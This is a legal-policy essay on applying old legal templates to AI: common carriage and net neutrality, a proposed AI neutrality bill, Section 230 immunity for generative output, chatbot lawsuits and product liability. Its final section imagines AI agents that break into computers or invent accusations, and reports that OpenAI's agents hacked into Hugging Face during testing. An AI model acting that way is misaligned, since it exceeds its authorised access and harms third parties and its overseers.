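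Carriers of goods also had to pay for almost any loss. Judges excused them only for acts of God and of public enemies, because a carrier could easily steal the goods or collude with thieves. The law of common carriage therefore combined equal service with strict liability, but it eventually separated the two for the telegraph.

### The telegraph in court

On the evening of 7 October 1856, a creditor named Parks paid the Alta California Telegraph Company to send a message to his agent in Stockton. A firm that owed him $1,800 had failed, and he wanted the agent to have its property seized before other creditors claimed it. An accident stopped the message, and nobody told Parks until nine the next morning. By the time his agent took a writ to the sheriff, other creditors had claimed everything.

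In *Parks v. Alta Cal. Tel. Co.* (1859), the California Supreme Court held a telegraph company to the same general rules as a carrier of goods. Justice Baldwin called them "old rules applied to new circumstances". He saw no difference between the obligation to carry a message along a wire and the obligation to carry a package along a route.

Few other courts agreed that a telegraph company should be liable for every error. California's legislators also changed course in 1874, amending a Civil Code that had originally made anyone who offered to carry messages for the public a common carrier. The California Supreme Court recounted the change in *66 Cal. 579*, an 1885 telegraph case. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Cook*, a federal court later took it as settled that telegraph companies in California were not common carriers, though they owed their customers "great care and diligence".

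The US Supreme Court explained why only part of the analogy worked in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894). A customer had sued over a mistake in a coded telegram. The company's terms limited its liability to the price of sending the message unless the customer paid 50% extra to have the receiving office telegraph it back for checking, which he had not done. Justice Gray held that telegraph companies must serve all customers alike but are not common carriers and do not have a carrier's liabilities. He reasoned that nobody can embezzle a telegram and that only the sender knows what it is worth.

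The two duties depended on different salient characteristics, to use Crootof and Ard's term. Strict liability depended on possession of valuable goods, which a telegraph company never had, while equal service depended on the public's need for the business. Judges could drop strict liability and keep equal service because judges had made both duties, but they have had much less freedom with statutes.

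### From railways to telephones

In 1887 the U.S. Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act*, which turned the railways' duties of fair pricing and equal treatment into federal law and created a commission to enforce them. The National Archives, in *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, calls railways the first industry under federal regulation, although the steamboat inspection laws are older. The act relied heavily on making prices public. Each railway had to print its prices in large type, keep copies in every depot, file them with the commission and charge exactly those prices. A farmer who suspected a competitor was getting a secret discount then had a published price to check against.

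Congress kept adding to the list of carriers. Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act* reprints the law with the year of each addition. Oil pipelines and sleeping-car companies were added in 1906, and telegraph, telephone and cable companies in 1910. Under the 1910 amendment, these companies were to be "considered and held to be common carriers" for the purposes of the act. This definition settled the status of telegraph companies, which the Supreme Court had said sixteen years earlier were not common carriers.

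The amendment also took power away from the states. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Boegli* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the amendment had created a uniform national rule, so states could no longer penalize companies for delivering interstate telegrams late. If Congress put AI companies under an existing federal regime, it could displace state AI laws in the same way, perhaps without debating whether to do so.

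The *Communications Act of 1934* gave a new U.S. agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), authority over telegraphs, telephones and radio. Title II of the act, on common carriers, closely follows the railway law, as its current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* shows.

| Duty | Interstate Commerce Act | Title II of the Communications Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Transport "upon reasonable request" (added in 1906) | Communication service "upon reasonable request" |
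| Prices | "Reasonable and just" | "Just and reasonable" |
| Discrimination | No difference in price for a "like and contemporaneous service" in substantially similar circumstances | No "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in prices, practices or facilities for a "like communication service" |
| Favouritism | No "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" | The same words |
| Published prices | Print, display and file them, with ten days' notice of an increase | Print, display and file them, with notice of any change (originally 30 days, now up to 120) |

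Some of the copying was indiscriminate. Section 201 (*47 USC 201*) still lets carriers charge different prices for "repeated" and "unrepeated" messages, although Western Union stopped sending telegrams in 2006. That leftover is harmless, but the rule on published prices, which lawyers call tariffs, caused far more trouble.

### The power to "modify"

Tariffs suited the telephone industry of 1934, when AT&T had a virtual monopoly. In the 1970s new technology made it cheaper for competitors such as MCI to enter the long-distance market. The FCC came to believe that tariff filing did more harm than good, because it imposed costs on new companies and helped rivals match one another's prices. Between 1982 and 1984 it made filing optional for almost every long-distance carrier except AT&T. In 1985 it banned those carriers from filing, but MCI persuaded an appeals court to overturn the ban. For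 both steps, the FCC relied on a clause that allowed it to "modify any requirement" in the section on tariffs.

In 1989 AT&T complained that MCI was charging prices it had not filed, and the dispute over optional filing reached the Supreme Court in 1994 as *MCI v. AT&T*. The Court ruled against the FCC by five votes to three. In the judgment, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Scalia read the FCC's power to "modify" the filing requirement as a power to make moderate changes. He wrote that one could say the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility, but only as understatement or sarcasm. The FCC had exempted every long-distance carrier but one, and the exempt carriers served about 40 percent of customers. Scalia also considered tariffs central to the act because other sections depended on them, including the one that defined an overcharge by reference to the filed price.

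Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought Congress had wanted to restrain a monopoly, and that competition now restrained every carrier without market power. The number of long-distance carriers had grown from 12 in 1982 to 482 a decade later. Scalia had considerable sympathy with the FCC's policy and accepted that it might be better than the old one, but Congress had not enacted it.

The Court read the clause as covering the form and contents of tariffs, and perhaps waivers in limited circumstances, but not dropping tariffs across most of an industry. The clause had looked broader, and the FCC had used it as a broad power to adapt for a decade. An AI regulator with power to "modify" a testing requirement could face the same limit if it wanted to replace testing with something else.

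The U.S. Congress supplied the missing power in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires the FCC to "forbear" from applying a rule, or set it aside, when three conditions hold. *Competition in provision of telecommunications service*, in the U.S. Code on govinfo, lists them: the rule is unnecessary for keeping prices and practices reasonable, consumers do not need it for their protection, and setting it aside serves the public interest. Later that year, the FCC ordered long-distance carriers to stop filing tariffs. This came fourteen years after it first made filing optional, even though hardly anyone on the Supreme Court had defended the old policy on its merits.

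### Two kinds of service

The 1996 act, which also contained Section 230, distinguished telecommunications services, whose providers are common carriers, from information services, whose providers are not. A telecommunications service transmits information the user chooses, without changing it, between points the user specifies. An information service offers the capability to store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information by means of telecommunications. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the division in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) to a 1980 FCC ruling that separated basic telephone service from computer processing offered over telephone lines.

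These categories fitted the internet of the 1990s. More than 90 percent of households with internet access dialled in over a telephone line, so one company usually carried the call and another connected it to the internet. Cable companies then began to sell both services together. In 2002 the FCC classified the combination as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld this in *Brand X*. The Court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the FCC's reasonable reading, as its *Chevron* doctrine then required. Justice Scalia dissented, comparing the cable companies to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' homes but denies that it offers delivery.

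Because courts deferred to the FCC, it could also change how it classified broadband. Later commissioners wanted net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing down particular websites. In 2010 they tried to impose such rules without classifying broadband as common carriage, but an appeals court held that only common carriers could have such duties. So in 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as common carriage. After that, the classification changed with the party in the White House.

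| FCC order | Category for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable companies only) | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | An appeals court upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit set it aside in January 2025 |

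The FCC never wanted to apply all of Title II to broadband. In 2024 it wanted the ban on discrimination but not price controls or tariffs, and by the government's account, the FCC set aside "the bulk" of the title's requirements. It could be this selective only because of forbearance, a power Congress had created to free telephone companies from old rules. Forbearance thus made it easier to apply some of those rules to a new industry.

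### After the end of deference

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, as the Sixth Circuit did for broadband six months later. Judge Griffin's argument relies on the statutory phrase "offering of a capability". He held that a broadband company can offer this capability without storing or processing anything itself, as long as its customers can use the service to retrieve what others have stored, such as a film on Netflix's servers.

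The FCC objected that people also retrieve information by telephone, so this reading would exclude even ordinary phone service, the standard example, from common carriage. Griffin answered that the act concerns stored data, and that a phone company only transmits what a speaker creates during the call. Voicemail and recorded menus do involve stored data, so he had to treat them as extras that don't change how the main service is classified.

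Griffin's ruling on mobile broadband is the clearer warning for agencies. A mobile service counts as common carriage if it connects with "the public switched network". Congress adopted that phrase in 1993 and told the FCC to define it. The FCC later updated its definition to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. Griffin held that the FCC could not change the phrase's original meaning to adapt to new technology. He relied partly on the word "the", which he read as referring to a single network, the telephone system.

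An agency that wants to apply an old statute to AI therefore has to persuade judges that its reading is the best one, whereas a reasonable reading used to be enough. A judge could still decide that a chatbot is a "product", or that its maker has engaged in an "unfair" practice, without changing what either word has long meant. But an agency will find it much harder to justify redefining a term on the grounds that the technology has changed.

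The end of deference also makes first interpretations last longer. Griffin gave weight to the FCC's earliest view of the 1996 act because the agency had formed it soon after the law passed and had held it for years. If other judges do the same, the officials who first interpret an AI statute will influence its meaning long after they have left. Under *Chevron* a new administration could replace their interpretation. Now a court's interpretation generally stays until a higher court or Congress changes it. This gives companies some stability, which broadband firms lacked when they faced four classifications in 22 years. But if a court adopts a poor analogy for AI in the next few years, no agency will be able to correct it.

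The rules could still vary from place to place. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, expects more disagreements between appeals courts, which only the Supreme Court can resolve. States can also make their own rules, and Cambridge notes in *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* that state laws such as California's 2018 net neutrality act still apply.

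Congress can still let an agency adapt a law, though judges decide how far the agency can go. The 1994 tariff case and the mobile ruling both suggest that legislators need to name the powers they want to grant. A general word like "modify" or "define" may not be enough to let a regulator drop a test or replace a compute threshold with a different measure.

Title II itself probably doesn't cover AI services, so a company that offers an AI model over the internet is very unlikely to count as a common carrier unless Congress passes a new law. Griffin quoted an FCC list of what information services do, which included processing information through "machine learning capabilities", and said that everyone agreed on how to classify the companies concerned.

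### A neutrality rule for AI models

In a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan propose such a law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to foundation models, which are general models that other firms adapt and build products on. They also sell products that compete with those firms' products. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that the three companies will use their control of the models to favour their own products, much as a railway might favour a coal mine it owned.

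Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf, with under a week's notice, that it would lose access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools. Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and another company bought Windsurf.

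The sample bill in *AI Neutrality* would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers, including their own products and companies they have invested in. The ban would cover prices, speed, access and "version availability" (which versions of a model a customer can use). Providers could still sell different tiers of service. They would have to publish their prices and policies on refusing service, and could not charge customers for switching to another model or use a customer's confidential information to compete with that customer.

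Ramzanali and Rajan modelled the central clause on section 202 of the Communications Act. The clause bans any "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage", the same words the railway act used 139 years earlier. But they left out price regulation and the requirement to file tariffs with an agency, the parts of Title II that the FCC had spent decades trying to escape.

They are too confident that the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could have argued that a firm about to belong to its main competitor is not in the same position as other customers. An early telephone case supports Windsurf on this point, since the court held that a telephone company could not deny one telegraph company the facilities it gave to that company's competitor. Anthropic could also have cited a shortage of computing capacity, since even telegraph companies had to accept messages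 only to the extent of their capacity. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Call Publishing Co* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed different charges for dissimilar services as long as the difference was not unreasonable. Judges would have to decide case by case how these rules apply to AI.

Model providers may also lack the market power needed to justify the rule. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic had 40 percent of spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI had held half the market only two years earlier, which suggests that a lead may not last. They reply that even a brief leader can do lasting damage to firms that depend on it, a pattern they call "serial monopoly". Windsurf's loss of customers within days is some evidence for this.

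Their draft nevertheless applies to every provider, however small. It defines a foundation model as a component that uses computational or statistical techniques to produce outputs from inputs, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. It also has no forbearance clause. If competition became strong enough to make the rule pointless, a regulator would be left, like the FCC in 1994, with a duty that suited an earlier market and no clear power to set it aside. Legislators could easily add a forbearance clause, since Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text only as a starting point.

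Fetter shows that from 1908 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, with exceptions for timber and for supplies they needed. This largely removed the temptation to favour their own freight, so nobody had to prove favouritism case by case. A similar law for AI would stop one company from selling both a model and a coding tool built on it, a drastic step that the neutrality bill does not take.

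### A model that is too dangerous to sell to everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. A strict duty of equal service would have forced it to sell the model to everyone or to no one.

The sample bill is less strict, because it bans only unreasonable discrimination. But deciding who may use Mythos counts as a decision about version availability, so Anthropic would have had to defend its choices. It could easily have justified refusing an anonymous customer with a credit card, but it would have had more trouble explaining why it refused a small security firm that did the same work as one of the chosen organizations and was losing clients to it.

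The bill's exceptions don't resolve this. Providers may refuse foreign adversaries and organizations on certain government lists, and they may comply with other laws. Anthropic restricted Mythos by its own choice, so an exception for legal compliance would not have covered that decision. A further exception mentions malicious activity and security incidents, but it is badly worded. Read literally, it means only that the law doesn't require providers to protect against such activity, not that they may refuse service in order to do so. Other passages in the paper make the intention clear, but judges who read statutes literally enough to attach weight to the word "the" might not correct the mistake.

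Even with better wording, that exception would mainly cover customers who misbehave. Anthropic turned away customers who had done nothing wrong, because of the harm the model could do if misused. The old duty to serve had related limits, since an innkeeper could refuse guests when the inn was full and a carrier could refuse dangerous goods. But gunpowder is dangerous whoever sends it, while the danger of a model's hacking ability depends on whether the customer uses it to repair software or to break into it. The provider often cannot tell in advance which a customer will do.

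A duty to serve would therefore need an exception based on what a model can do, as well as one based on how a customer behaves. A provider could use safety as a pretext, since it runs the tests and may profit from keeping competitors out. Legislators could require it to set its criteria before choosing customers, apply them to its own product teams and the companies it has invested in, and give reasons when it refuses someone. The security firm would then have grounds for an appeal. The sample bill would require providers to publish their policies on refusing service, but detailed criteria would tell attackers what to pretend to be. A provider could instead give those details to a regulator in confidence.

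The exception would also need a time limit, because the reasons for a restriction can fade quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards might need an exception too, since some customers get worse service because of what they ask. And someone outside the company would have to judge whether a restriction was still justified. The research group Epoch AI concluded the same month that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Judges are poorly equipped to decide how many months of restricted access such evidence supports. After *Loper Bright*, an agency could decide this only if Congress had clearly given it that job.

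## Platform immunity: whether those who gain from a rule keep it in place

Platform immunity protects an online service from liability for other people's messages. Unlike common carriage, which obliges a company to carry such messages, it leaves the service free to remove the ones it dislikes. Congress passed the American version, Section 230, in 1996, largely to undo one trial judge's ruling. Section 230 may have lasted because powerful companies defend it, or because its critics can't agree on what should replace it.

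### Publishers and distributors

Before the internet, American defamation law distinguished between businesses that edited other people's words and businesses that only sold them. A newspaper that printed a defamatory letter was a publisher, as liable as the person who wrote it. A bookshop was a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamatory passage, because nobody could expect a bookseller to read every book in stock.

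In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied this distinction to an online service. CompuServe offered a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, and a competitor of the newsletter sued for defamation. Another company wrote the newsletter and uploaded it directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The judge compared the service to an electronic library and held that CompuServe was not liable because it had no reason to know about the statements.

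Prodigy, a rival service, moderated its bulletin boards. It published rules on content, screened posts for offensive words and appointed people who could delete messages. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this moderation made Prodigy a publisher. Under the two rulings, a service that removed nothing was safer from defamation claims than one that removed some offensive posts.

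### What Section 230 protects

Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, responded with a bill in 1995. Its main sentence, which EFF's *Section 230* (2019) reprints, became law the next year. It bars courts from treating any "provider or user" of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". This protects social networks, newspapers that host comments and people who forward emails. A separate provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 47, § 230* dealt directly with Prodigy's problem by protecting services that remove material they consider objectionable.

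Most disputes are about the word "another". The U.S. Code defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A service that helps create a post is therefore also a provider of that post, and loses its protection even if someone else created most of it. The protection also does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

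Judges soon read the main sentence broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave Kenneth Zeran's first name and telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received a stream of abuse and death threats. He complained to AOL and sued it for being slow to remove the posts. He argued that Congress had ruled out only publisher liability, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor that knew about the problem.

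In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher and that Section 230 therefore protected AOL even after Zeran's complaint. The judges reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone objected to. Other courts followed, and *Section 230*, Holmes's overview for Congress, describes a wide variety of lawsuits that the law now rules out. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that courts had read too much into the text. Congress could have reversed Prodigy's defeat and kept the rule from *Cubby*, so much of today's protection comes from judges who interpreted the law in its first two years.

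The main limit on platform immunity came in 2008, in a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. An appeals court held that the site had helped to develop any illegal preferences it required users to state, but not what they wrote in an open comment box. A service now loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

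### Why the text has survived

Members of Congress have proposed dozens of changes to Section 230. These are among the more serious attempts:

| Year | Proposal | Change to Section 230 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FOSTA | Exception for sex trafficking | Became law |
| 2020 | Executive order by President Trump | A narrower reading by the FCC | President Biden revoked it in 2021 |
| 2020–23 | EARN IT Act | Exception for child sexual abuse material | A Senate committee approved it three times, but it got no floor vote |
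| 2021 | SAFE TECH Act | Exceptions for advertising, civil rights, harassment and wrongful death | No vote |
| 2023 | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Exception for generative AI | One senator blocked a request to pass it by unanimous consent |
| 2024 | House draft bill | Expiry at the end of 2025 | A hearing, but no vote |
| 2025 | Sunset Section 230 Act | Repeal after two years | Referred to a Senate committee |

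FOSTA is the only major cut to Section 230 immunity so far. It passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230*, it lets victims sue over sex trafficking, and lets states prosecute it, despite Section 230. It also created a federal crime of running a website to promote prostitution.

FOSTA's measured benefits were small. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that prosecutors had used the act's new criminal provision once in three years, and that no court had awarded a victim damages under it. Federal agents had already seized Backpage, the site that prompted the law, under older statutes a few days before the president signed the act. Other sites moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements. In a small survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their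 supporters, about a third of respondents reported more violence from clients afterwards, though they may not have been typical. Defenders of Section 230 now cite FOSTA against every further exception.

Large platforms profit most from the law, but many others depend on it. Wikipedia, review sites and hobby forums could not afford to defend a lawsuit over each contested post. Individual users can rely on it too. In 2006 California's Supreme Court used it to protect a woman who had reposted someone else's article. The 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada contains a similar rule, so repealing the law could also complicate trade policy.

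The people who want to change Section 230 also want opposite changes. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* recounts how the parties diverged after 2016. Democrats have mostly proposed exceptions that would make platforms remove more content, such as health misinformation. Republicans who think platforms are biased against conservatives want them to remove less. A bill that satisfies one side tends to repel the other, so Section 230 would survive even if no company spent anything on lobbying.

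Cases where reformers agreed help separate the two explanations. They agreed almost completely on sex trafficking, and Congress passed FOSTA. But the large platforms' trade association had dropped its opposition a few months earlier, after changes to the Senate bill, so the vote does not show that Congress will override the platforms. The EARN IT Act, which did not pass, is better evidence for the power of those who gain from the rule. It had support from both parties in committee and technology companies opposed it, but so did civil liberties groups, which feared it would weaken encryption.

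The latest repeal bill points more towards disagreement over what should replace the immunity. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has five Republican and five Democratic sponsors, who can agree on repeal because it leaves that question open. When the Medill News Service asked about the bill's chances in committee, one sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, said he would like a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which had stronger support. Another sponsor, Josh Hawley, when asked about the technology lobby, said it was time to put people on the record. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety*, a witness proposed keeping the immunity only for platforms that met new duties on privacy, transparency and compatibility with rivals.

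Reformers disagree even about child safety. In *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the House passed a package of bills in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential. Companies don't need to defeat a reform that the two chambers can't agree on. They may also prefer some reforms to the present law. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested that platforms should have to show they have systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, and a small competitor might struggle to build them.

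### How courts have narrowed it anyway

Congress has left most of Section 230's text alone, but judges have narrowed the protection it gives companies. Families, schools and states have sued social media firms over features such as endless feeds, arguing that the design hurt children regardless of what other users had posted. In February 2026 a federal judge let a Kentucky school district's claims go ahead on this basis, according to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026). The next month jurors in California and New Mexico found against social media companies. Meta has since asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the California verdict. It argues that the plaintiff was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

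In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company whose Section 230 defence is rejected early in a case must usually wait until the end to appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, argue that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak lawsuits as early as possible, and that courts have removed much of that value. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects services of every size to face longer and costlier cases. A hobby forum probably can't pay for years of litigation as Meta can.

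The companies have kept the statute but lost some of its protection. Their opponents must win at every stage in Congress to change the law, but a plaintiff in court needs only one judge to accept a new way of describing the harm.

### Whether a model's output is someone else's information

A chatbot's answer fits the text of Section 230 poorly. The user asked the question and other people wrote the training data, but none of them wrote the harmful sentence. The developer built and trained the system that wrote it, so it is hard to deny that the developer is responsible "in part" for creating it.

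The issue came up at the Supreme Court in February 2023, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked during the argument that AI can now generate poetry and polemics. He thought such output would not be protected because it goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" content, which Section 230 lists among the functions of the software it protects. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark is not binding. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that many legal experts agree with him, and Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said the same.

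The case for coverage starts from that same list, because a tool that summarizes web pages could be said to digest them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, also argue that a generative tool is neutral because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Brown (2026) adds in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding generative AI could hold back innovation and deprive people of useful tools. The neutrality argument is persuasive for a spelling checker but less so for a system that supplies the unlawful part itself, because the Roommates.com ruling depended on what the service contributed, regardless of what its users wanted.

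Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, drew roughly this line in two decisions on 24 March 2026, both about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had taken the scammers' ideas and written new text and images for them. Seeborg held that this language was "still the creation of Meta" and refused immunity. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case under Section 230.

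Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' case in June because federal securities law displaces state claims based on a company's own false statements, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains on his blog in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The argument that had got the plaintiffs past Section 230 defeated them at this next stage. No appeals court has therefore reviewed Seeborg's view of generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with a 2024 ruling from the same district that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The two rulings conflict less than it may seem, because X's AI was deciding what to do with other people's words.

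Section 230 does not apply in Germany, but a Munich court reached a similar result in 2026. Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to Moody, Masnick and colleagues (*liability*), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. A search engine that quotes a page word for word would have a much stronger argument that it is passing on someone else's information.

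X hosts pictures and also makes them, through its built-in chatbot, Grok. A user could tag Grok under a photograph with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would make the picture and post it publicly. Four people have brought a proposed class action over such images. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in August xAI was trying to pause the case and move it to Texas. xAI has also sued a user who allegedly made child abuse images with Grok, and *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts that case with the suits against the company. X could plausibly claim immunity for hosting a picture that a user had made elsewhere, but would find it much harder to claim immunity for one that its own model made.

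### The chatbot cases

Most lawsuits over chatbots have gone ahead without much argument about Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts have dealt with them under product liability, negligence, discrimination and defamation law.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who she said had become obsessed with a chatbot on the Character.AI service, killed himself. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to accept this so early in the case, and Futurism quotes her as saying the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no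 higher court will review her reasoning in that case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It said in its answer that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

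A San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with 12 similar cases in January 2026. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. A separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, is proceeding before Judge Seeborg. In Delaware, a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit over what Google's AI had told people about him. She left the novel questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

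State governments have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June and followed by eight more states on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This is a sensible way round Section 230, since a company's statements about its own product are plainly its own words.

### Product liability as the rival template

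Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In a landmark 1916 case, New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. From the 1960s, courts also held manufacturers liable for some defects even if they had been careful. A plaintiff can usually sue over a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or a missing warning. To judge a design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

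Product liability law is hard to apply to AI because it covers things more readily than ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit heard a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the information in a book is not a product, but that an aeronautical chart is, because a pilot uses it as a tool, and it suggested that software might be one too. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms resembles both a book and a tool. Judge Conway allowed Garcia's product claims only as far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts that the judge in the California social media cases dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue. Plaintiffs may therefore not need to show that an app is a product.

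The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and close off arguments for immunity under Section 230, according to the National Law Review. Plaintiffs could bring claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability. A supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* called it a chance not to repeat the mistake of shielding social media from "all accountability". That overstates what Section 230 does, but the worry about timing is reasonable, because taking away an immunity is harder than refusing to grant it in the first place.

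Another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on AI developers and repeal Section 230 after two years. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes it as a move towards product liability. Unlike the bill that would only repeal Section 230, this draft would at least specify what rules apply to AI afterwards.

### Agents that act without instruction

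Both templates assume that a person is closely involved, as the author of a post or the user of a product, but an AI agent may do things nobody asked for. The table applies existing law to four examples, and a court could well disagree with some of the answers.

| What the agent does | Section 230 | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a user's own defamatory text | Probably protects the developer | Unlikely to apply |
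| Invents an accusation and posts it on a forum | Protects the forum, but probably not the developer | Usually doesn't cover harm to reputation |
| Breaks into a company's computers to finish a task | Doesn't apply, because the claim is about an act and not a publication | May cover physical damage, but usually not purely financial loss |
| Does the same in a test before release | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, because nobody has sold the product |

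Section 230 protects developers less as agents become more independent. The argument that an agent is a neutral tool depends on the user's input, so when the agent chooses its own steps, the developer can't attribute the result to anyone else. The law could still matter a great deal to websites, which would have immunity for whatever other companies' agents post on them.

Product liability works better, because the victim doesn't have to be a customer or show that anyone gave an order. But the victim must identify a safer design, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how a model was trained. The rules on financial loss leave a larger gap, since an agent is more likely to leak data or spend money than to cause physical injury. In December 2025 a New York federal judge also dismissed addiction claims because state law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative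 AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident. Such claims make misbehaviour easier to foresee and so easier to prove, but also give companies a reason to disclose less.

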